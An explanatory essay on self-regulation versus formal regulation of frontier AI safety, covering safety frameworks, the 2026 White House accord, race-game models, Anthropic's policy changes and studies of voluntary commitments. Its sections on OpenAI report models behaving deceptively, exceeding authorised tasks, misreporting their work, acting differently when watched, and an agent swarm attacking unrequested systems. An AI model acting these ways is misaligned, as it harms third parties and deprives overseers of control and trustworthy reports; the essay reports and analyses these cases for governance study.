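# Self-regulation and formal regulation of AI safety, and what companies tell regulators

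## What are self-regulation and formal regulation, and what lies between them?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make many of the decisions about its safety themselves, including which dangers to test a new model for, which protections to add, and how much to tell a government about the results. Self-regulation means rules that a company or an industry writes and enforces itself, while formal regulation means rules that a public authority makes and can back with legal penalties. Both kinds of rules govern AI safety. But in most places, if a company finds while testing an unreleased model that it can do something dangerous, no law determines what the company must do next or whom it must inform.

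Anthropic and OpenAI, two rival companies, described a case of this kind in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). They reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret, tightened security around their most capable models, and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Neither company pointed to a law that required any of this. The government's influence was also limited. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, but AFP's reporters, in the Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography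 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took the joint statement as a sign that the companies were continuing it.

### Models, safety frameworks and what only the developer knows

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. That definition is too imprecise for a law, so legislators usually set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares the main thresholds. California's law applies above 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The European Union's heaviest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and EU officials can extend them to smaller models. Using estimates from the research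 group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the higher threshold in May 2026 and around fifteen between the two. The three came from OpenAI and xAI. None came from Anthropic or Google, probably because companies often don't disclose their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it.

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without the controls that the company built around it. Nearly all the rules that CSIS compared therefore require some protection for the weights.

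A safety framework is a company's written policy on which severe risks it tests for, what results trigger safeguards, and who decides. Many of its commitments have an if-then form: if tests suggest that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, then the company restricts access to it in specified ways. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, the thresholds they set, and what a company must do when a model crosses one. Most began as purely private documents, but California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (S.B. 53) now requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework.

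Regulators face information asymmetry because AI companies know things about their products that regulators do not. Bengio and colleagues list what developers know and often keep to themselves, including their training data, the safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal tests. Leading companies also have internal models that are more capable than any available to the public. Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping a model secure, but it can also hide bad practice.

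Information asymmetry differs from shared ignorance. Researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and a duty to report would do little about this because the developer knows little more than the regulator. Such a duty could be much more useful for informing the regulator of a worrying test result that a company already has.

The cryptography case gives a small example of something only the developer can know. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had reported their discoveries to the government promptly, but in the same statement they declined to publish exactly when they had made them. They may have good reasons, since a timeline might give an attacker hints about the method. But the public cannot check whether the report was prompt, and officials can check only against records that the companies hold.

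### The public bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST does not list a power to block a release among the centre's tasks, which include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses a new name that follows a presidential order of 29 September 2026 directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The older abbreviation is still common, including in the centre's own news items.

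The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a British government body that evaluates frontier models. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models and can apply the heaviest duties to a model below the compute threshold if it considers the model risky enough. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law, which lets it act against deceptive claims and inadequate safeguards even where no AI law exists. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, enforce state AI laws. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of S.B. 53, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

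### Six steps from private policy to government approval

The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of 23 consumer protection schemes, defines self-regulation as groups of firms agreeing to follow rules they made themselves. For AI, the definition has to be broader, because the most common arrangement is a single company with its own policy. Self-regulation is also not always voluntary. The OECD found that some countries license financial firms only if they join their industry's scheme.

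In co-regulation, the law sets a duty and companies write much of the detail, or a public body oversees private rules. The OECD places it on a continuum between self-regulation and government regulation. The EU's treatment of frontier models is a fair example. The AI Act imposes four broadly worded duties (evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity), and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out measures for meeting them.

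The table divides the continuum into six steps, from the least public authority to the most.

| Step | Example | Who writes the rule | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company's own policy | A safety framework | The company | The company, sometimes with testers it invites | Bad publicity; possible FTC action if the company misled customers |
| A joint industry pledge | US advertising's self-regulatory scheme | A group of companies | The group, or a body it sets up | Pressure from the group; referral to a regulator |
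| A pledge made to a government | The White House accord of September 2026 | Companies and officials, by agreement | The company, its board and an outside auditor | Political embarrassment, but no penalty under the pledge itself |
| A law requiring the company to publish and follow its own policy | California's S.B. 53 | The legislature sets the duty; the company writes the policy | The state attorney general, helped by anyone who reads the policy | Civil penalties |
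| A law requiring outside audit | Illinois's S.B. 315 | The legislature sets the duty; the yardstick may still be the company's own policy | An independent evaluator | Legal penalties for skipping the audit; the effect of a bad result depends on the law |
| Government approval before release | No US or EU statute for frontier models | The legislature or an agency | A public agency | The company may not lawfully release the model |

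Public authority takes over in stages down the table. Under a publish-and-follow law, the state imposes the penalty but the company still chooses most of what it promises, so a company with an undemanding policy can comply quite easily. The penalty may also matter little to the company. For a developer at California's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the largest developers have far higher revenues.

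Governments can also help enforce joint pledges. According to the OECD, the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own watchdog, refers advertisers that ignore its recommendations to the FTC. The FTC then reviews the case and may take action.

A rule's legal status can change while its content stays much the same. The US toy industry wrote a safety standard for itself in 1976. It later became a formal industry standard, and according to the OECD, the US product safety regulator had made it mandatory by 2012.

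The pledge in the table is the most recent large one in AI; earlier ones date from 2023 and 2024. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Its text, quoted at length in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits". First, the company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, a committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. The signatories added that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

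On paper, the accord looks much like a law requiring outside audits, except that no law requires the audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work on common standards, but until they have some, two companies could both keep to the accord while using very different audits.

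A scheme is harder to place on the range when its legal form and practical effect differ. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, is formally voluntary and lets developers give the US government access to their models before release. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) covered a White House meeting with the major AI companies about the government's unpublished rules for frontier models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the arrangement has become equivalent to licensing in practice, because the president in effect decides what standards a model must meet and when a company may release it.

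Whether that is right depends on what would happen to a company that declined to take part, which can't be determined from the order's voluntary form. But companies had reason to be cautious. On 12 June 2026, within days of the order, the government used export controls to cut off non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. This was blunt formal regulation, under powers not specific to AI safety. A company that saw this might well treat a voluntary review as not entirely optional. So the federal scheme belongs with the pledges in its legal form, but may belong much further down the table in its effect.

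Existing law also applies to the arrangements at the top of the table. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) cites FTC actions against two companies, DoNotPay and Air AI, over claims about AI that they could not substantiate. Those cases concerned what a product could do for its customers. It is less clear whether the FTC would win against a company that broke a promise in its safety framework, but publishing a promise exposes a company to some legal risk that a private intention does not.

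### Safeguards and disclosure are separate choices

Adopting safeguards and telling the authorities are separate decisions, though discussions of voluntary action often treat them as one. Anthropic and OpenAI did both in the cryptography case, but a company can do either without the other.

The White House accord commits companies to safeguards but requires them to report only to a committee of their own board. If an auditor found that a model had broken into an outside computer system during testing, the company could fix the fault and comply fully with the accord without telling the government, unless some other rule required a report.

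NIST announced in 2026 that CAISI would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements let officials learn about a model before the public can use it. NIST describes them as covering evaluation and research, and nothing in that description commits a company to change or delay a model if the evaluators find something bad. BBB National Programs draws a similar line between review and accountability. In review, government and industry exchange information. Accountability also needs standards and some independent way of assessing conduct against them. BBB National Programs runs industry self-regulation schemes, so it has an interest in recommending them, but the distinction seems sound to me even so.

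Adding safeguards and telling the government also protect against different things. Safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own models make it harder for users of those models to attack widely used cryptography, but they don't help if another developer's model finds the same weakness. To guard against that, the people who run banks, networks and government systems have to replace the vulnerable cryptography, and they need a warning to do it in time. That warning came through the government on 2 December, when the NSA urged a faster move to newer standards in an announcement that referred to the companies' discoveries. Telling the government would not have stopped anyone from misusing the companies' models.

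S.B. 53 distinguishes between telling the authorities and telling the public about models that a developer uses only internally. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers removed risk assessments of such models from the bill's public disclosure requirements. Developers must instead send summaries of the assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. This is one of the few cases where the law already requires the company with a dangerous unreleased model to tell somebody.

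## Why would a company restrain itself before the law requires it?

Safeguards take money, staff and time, and where no law requires them, a rival may skip them. Even so, in 2026 the leading AI companies shelved products and postponed training runs that the law allowed. How long such restraint can last depends mainly on what a company loses when its rivals don't follow, and on how much outsiders can see.

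### Reasons to act early, and the trouble with each

The simplest reason is that a model can cause harm before a law is passed. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its model can restrict access the same week, while a statute may take years. But the company can do this only for its own model. Anthropic built its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version of its safety framework, around this difficulty. The company argued that if one developer pauses to add protections while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is probably too pessimistic about a company with the most capable model, because that model is the one most worth stealing or misusing, so securing it should prevent more harm than securing an average one.

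Companies' knowledge of their own models also helps them choose protections that work, but the people with this knowledge have a financial interest in which protections are chosen. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead, though they must share the decision with the board and, in some circumstances, submit the assessment to outside reviewers. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) sees "many huge problems" with letting a government block models while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but still prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities on everyone else's behalf.

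A company can rewrite a policy much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that research on AI risk could easily take decades to mature, and suggested that companies meanwhile treat safety commitments like new products, releasing a rough version, noticing what fails and improving it. Under this approach, early policies will be vague and poorly justified, so critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its policy and whether it settles the questions it left open.

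Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and had changed it four times by February 2026. But a company that can easily revise its policy can also loosen it. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled one of the intervals that trigger a comprehensive assessment, from three to six months' worth of improvements to a model, because the shorter interval had made its teams test too often. That change may well have been sensible, but a statute would have made it harder, along with the much larger retreat of February 2026.

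When companies adopt safeguards early, lawmakers can also learn from measures that have already been tried. In a post explaining the new policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its "ASL-3" safeguards, which mainly guard against chemical and biological misuse, had proved feasible at a reasonable cost since it activated them in May 2025. Legislators can use such reports instead of guessing what a company can afford, but the reports are much weaker evidence of how much protection is enough.

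A company may also restrain itself to protect or improve its reputation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies heavily on this motive in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which describes a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes exert similar pressure. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that it is noisy, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not those practices decided their choice. The mechanism also works only for practices that outsiders can recognise and admire, and few recruits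 will choose an employer for the quality of its network monitoring.

Liability rewards care more directly. A company whose carelessness injures someone may owe damages under ordinary negligence law, and courts often compare its conduct with that of careful firms in the same industry. But this incentive is limited because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a shortcut has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. A company worth $500 billion stands to lose only $500 million in expectation, so on purely financial grounds it would take the shortcut if that saved more than $500 million. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei rejects the idea that liability alone could ensure safety and calls for regulation as well.

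None of these reasons resolves the complaint that nobody elected the companies. Anthropic's policy requires it to explain whether a model's benefits to the world justify the risks, so a private company makes that judgement on behalf of people who bear the risk and may never use the model. The companies more or less concede the point. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, reports that OpenAI's leaders believe society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The best defence of acting early is that it is a stopgap, because until there is a public standard, a company that doesn't set its own leaves the level of risk to whoever is least careful.

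### A race between two companies

A simple game shows why good reasons for restraint may not be enough. Companies A and B are each about to release a new model. Each can add safeguards, or skip them and release sooner. The numbers give the value of each outcome to each company.

| | B safeguards | B skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A safeguards | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A skips | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

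If B safeguards, A gets 3 by safeguarding and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 1 by safeguarding and 2 by skipping. Skipping is better by 1 in either case, so A doesn't have to guess what B will do. The same is true for B, so both skip and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both safeguarded. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Both companies in the game end up without safeguards, even though each would prefer that both had them. Employees of real AI companies describe a similar problem. In a 2026 statement reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support work on the technical and governance tools that would let everyone slow down together.

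If skipping carries an expected penalty E, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, then skipping is worth 4 − E against a rival that safeguards and 2 − E against a rival that skips. Safeguarding is still worth 3 and 1 in those two cases, so it is the better choice in both when E is greater than 1.

If the fine is five times what a company gains by breaking the rule, the chance of detection has to be above 20% to deter the company. If the fine is twice the gain, the chance has to be above 50%. If the fine is less than the gain, even certain detection won't change the company's choice. California's maximum of $1 million per violation might well be too low to deter a company, since a few weeks' lead over a rival is probably worth far more. A company that broke several duties at once would owe more, and the publicity might hurt it more than the fine.

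The detection chance depends on what the regulator can see. A model's release is public, but it is much harder to see that a company skipped a test or ran a powerful model internally without monitoring it, because the evidence sits in the company's own records. If the detection chance falls from 20% to 10%, the fine must double from 5 to 10 to have the same effect. Inspectors, reporting duties and protection for employees who speak up all raise the detection chance, so they can substitute for heavier fines. A company that voluntarily opens its records to officials raises its own chance of a penalty without changing its rival's.

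A reward for safeguarding works as well as a penalty for skipping, as long as it is worth more than 1. Amodei expects recruits and customers to provide that reward. Promises that depend on the rival's conduct could also work, without any fine. If each company promises to safeguard as long as the other does, and each can check, then a company that skips ends up with 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it gets by safeguarding. At present, though, companies largely can't check. InfoCom reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models at some point in 2026 to work on safety and security. It accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, and it now argues for shared ones.

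The game includes only the companies' gains and losses, so an outcome worth 2 to each could be disastrous for everyone else, and one worth 3 to each might still involve too few safeguards. It also treats the companies as equals, but a follower that learns from the leader is in a different position, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues. The article estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If US companies held each model back for a further six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Skipping alone would then be worth less than 4 to the follower. The same analysis finds that cutting American computing power would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate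 it. Two companies as evenly matched as Anthropic and OpenAI don't have a follower's weaker incentive to skip.

### What evolutionary models of the race add

Evolutionary models replace the game's two companies, which reason about each other, with a population of development teams that copy whatever has been working for others. The Anh Han, a computer scientist, has built several such models of AI races with colleagues. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by Han, Pereira and colleagues, teams compete to be the first to dominate some area of AI. Unsafe teams move faster than safe ones but risk a disaster that wipes out their winnings.

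The result depends on how likely the disaster is. In the simplest version, the race is short, the prize is large, safeguards are cheap, and unsafe teams move s times as fast as safe ones. The teams do better on average by developing safely if the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/s. But safe development spreads through the population only if the chance is above 1 − 1/(3s). The second threshold is higher because an unsafe team also takes the whole prize from any safe team it races against.

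If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, those thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, teams that cut corners fail so often that safety spreads without any regulation. Below 33%, the teams are better off taking the risk, and a rule against it mostly slows useful work. The kind of dilemma shown in the table above arises only between the two, where the teams would gain from a rule that none of them would follow alone. Han and colleagues use "over-regulation" to mean applying a penalty that helps in the middle range to the low range, where it does damage. However, their calculation counts only the effects on the teams. If a disaster also hurts the public, safety becomes worthwhile at a lower chance of disaster, but teams still adopt it unprompted only above 78%, so a rule would help over a wider range.

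In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues studied an arrangement in which teams could choose to sign an agreement to develop safely, and sanctions fell only on those that signed and then cheated. In short races, this led to the socially better outcome at every level of risk. Teams had little reason to sign when the risk was low, but plenty of reason when it was moderate.

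This is weaker support for voluntary commitments than it appears, because in the model only the decision to join is voluntary. A team that has signed faces punishment by its peers or an institution if it breaks its word. The AI companies' pledges of 2026 mostly lack such punishment. California's S.B. 53 comes somewhat closer to the model, since it penalises a large developer that breaks its own published framework, although the developer can't opt out of having one.

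### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause alone

When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it restated a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The company later said this meant reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. In the game, this is a promise to safeguard even when the rival skips and accept a payoff of 1.

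Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the promise. Anthropic now separates the steps it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve highly capable models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. Anthropic will then delay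 until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

These conditions leave a large gap, because Anthropic has not promised to delay at all in a close race where at least one rival's safeguards are weak or can't be verified. That fairly describes 2026. Amodei has said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

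Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, politics had moved away from safety rules and towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic added that it could have kept the old promise in name by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but had decided against this.

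The last two reasons are close to the logic of the game, in which a company faces no penalty for skipping safeguards and a large disadvantage if it adopts them alone. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason to drop a promise. Anthropic reported that in doubtful cases it had put the safeguards in place anyway, so the ambiguity had not stopped it from protecting its own models. The ambiguity had, however, made it harder for the company to persuade others to act too.

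Critics reply that a promise which depends on rivals may never take effect. In June, *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, made this objection to another Anthropic pledge, to slow down only if every competitor did, on the grounds that one of them never would. The problem gets worse when several companies reserve the same freedom, because each can cite another's conduct to justify its own. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), OpenAI changed its framework in 2025 to allow looser requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Separately, thezvi questions Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, because the essay gives no reason to think that the company would notice.

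In the policy's defence, a promise that a company can keep is worth more than one it would break under pressure. Version 3.0 also added some duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve.

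The episode is good evidence that competition weakens unilateral promises, since Anthropic had built its reputation on safety and still gave up such a promise, naming competition as a cause. But Anthropic wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals continued. The episode therefore doesn't show whether the company would have kept the promise in that situation.

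### The first pacing essay

By September, Amodei was arguing for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

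The essay proposes that companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, but did not commit to slowing down on its own. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

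The commitment on evaluators is the best evidence from 2026 for a race to the top. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon supported the proposal, and that OpenAI said it would admit evaluators too. A more burdensome form of restraint might not have spread so quickly. Evaluators take up staff time and may learn trade secrets, but they don't by themselves make a company lose its lead. Even so, thezvi finds that the companies haven't given evaluators truly employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to protect. President Trump rejected limits on the rate of progress, which would hold a company back much more, and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

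### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking back, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

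The fault seems to have come partly from making the model more persistent. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that OpenAI had reduced what it calls model laziness, the tendency to stop before a task is complete. The new model was better at pushing through obstacles, but some of these were limits it should have respected. It sometimes turned to outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Jain said the balance was difficult to find.

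No law required OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company gave up a launch date it had been working towards, so a company can at least sometimes act on its own bad test results. But the decision was easier because the faults would also have annoyed customers. An agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI had meant to put this one into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. The free-riding problem is worst for a model that serves its users well but endangers other people, and this case doesn't show what OpenAI would do with such a model.

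The company's handling of an earlier Astra model is closer to that case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, disclosed early evidence that the model might cross the company's highest threshold for dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and test further. According to Rodriguez, the safety testers then found that the model could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. They told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it.

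The two decisions could be consistent, since one model failed a test while the other's tests were inconclusive, and a company could reasonably treat these differently. But OpenAI itself decided how to treat doubt, and a regulator might have reversed the burden of proof. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during intense public scrutiny, after the Hugging Face incident and after an experimental model had got into an Australian health database, so the decision is weak evidence of what the company would do under less scrutiny. And withholding a model from customers doesn't stop work on it. OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model, and Jain's remarks about a particularly high bar concerned models released to users.

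### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November Amodei published the second essay and announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and had built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. The essay also sets out principles for legislation. In a passage thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that nobody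 should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Much of the difference arises because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving existing models and methods while the training run waits, and can use those models to help. They may also be getting faster at this. A few weeks earlier, the evaluation nonprofit METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

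The figure of 2 to 3 days comes from a model of AI progress with wide uncertainty, and it measures only lost time. Anthropic said the delay was meant to let it protect its model weights and improve alignment before training something more powerful. If six weeks of work prevents a theft of the weights, the delay was worthwhile even if it didn't postpone AI progress at all. But if the delay sets Anthropic back only a few days, it is a weak test of the game's prediction that companies will avoid restraint when it would set them back a lot.

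Anthropic announced another measure that may matter more. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping such a rule throughout a period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate and compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and a small first step.

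It is also unclear how much of this outsiders can verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough for training to begin, and it also draws the line between capabilities research, which the 14-day rule forbids, and safety research, which the rule allows. But Tech Trenches concedes that something real probably happened. In October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its public share sale, and a company that makes a false statement in a prospectus risks legal penalties. The best evidence that this voluntary delay took place is therefore a disclosure made under securities law, which is unrelated to AI safety.

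WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that restraint can be profitable. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and according to Tech Trenches a major index provider was adding them to its indexes at that day's close, which obliged index funds to buy.

Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. An extension while OpenAI and others kept training would set the company back more than the first six weeks did, and would be better evidence of how far it is willing to restrain itself alone.

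## Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises?

Companies have been making safety promises to governments since July 2023, well before OpenAI and Anthropic began delaying models. Outsiders can confirm that companies have done roughly half of what they promised the White House that year. For most of the other half, the public evidence doesn't show whether they kept their promises. The clearest breaches are of promises to publish something by a certain date, because anyone can check those.

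### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what all 16 companies did next. The table summarises each commitment and shows who would learn something if a company kept it.

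| Commitment | What the companies promised | Who would learn something |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | To have staff and outside experts attack new models in search of dangers | The outside experts |
| Information sharing | To work towards sharing information on risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards | Other companies and governments |
| Weight security | To protect unreleased model weights from theft and from insiders | Nobody |
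| Third-party reporting | To reward outsiders who find weaknesses | The company |
| Watermarking | To mark AI-made images and audio so that people can identify them | Anyone who sees or hears them |
| Public reporting | To publish each model's abilities, limits, proper uses and safety tests | The public |
| Research on societal risks | To study bias, privacy and other harms, and to strengthen safety teams | Nobody in particular |
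| Society's greatest challenges | To support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and public education about AI | Students, workers and citizens |

Only the information-sharing commitment covers telling a government things the public doesn't know, and its wording is weak. The companies agreed to "work toward" sharing, which a company could claim to be doing for years without passing on a single test result. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never built a better model than OpenAI's GPT-4 had promised very little about its models. The September version extended the scope to any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

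In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House's list. The newcomers included xAI, the French company Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The signatories promised to manage severe risks better, to be accountable for developing models safely, and to be transparent with outsiders. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, they pledged red-team testing and protection of model weights, much as in 2023. The main new promise about sharing information was to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Governments and the public can learn from a framework how a company intends to respond to a dangerous result, but not whether it has found one.

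### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Few of the White House commitments specify what would count as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues split the eight into 30 indicators, each taken from the original text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if it had published enough evidence to satisfy it, and 0 otherwise. They used only documents that the companies had released by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses.

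Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this agreement substantial, but two people answering by coin flip would agree on about 50%. So even with yes-or-no questions and detailed criteria, it was often unclear whether a company had kept its word. The researchers say this is largely because the commitments were vague.

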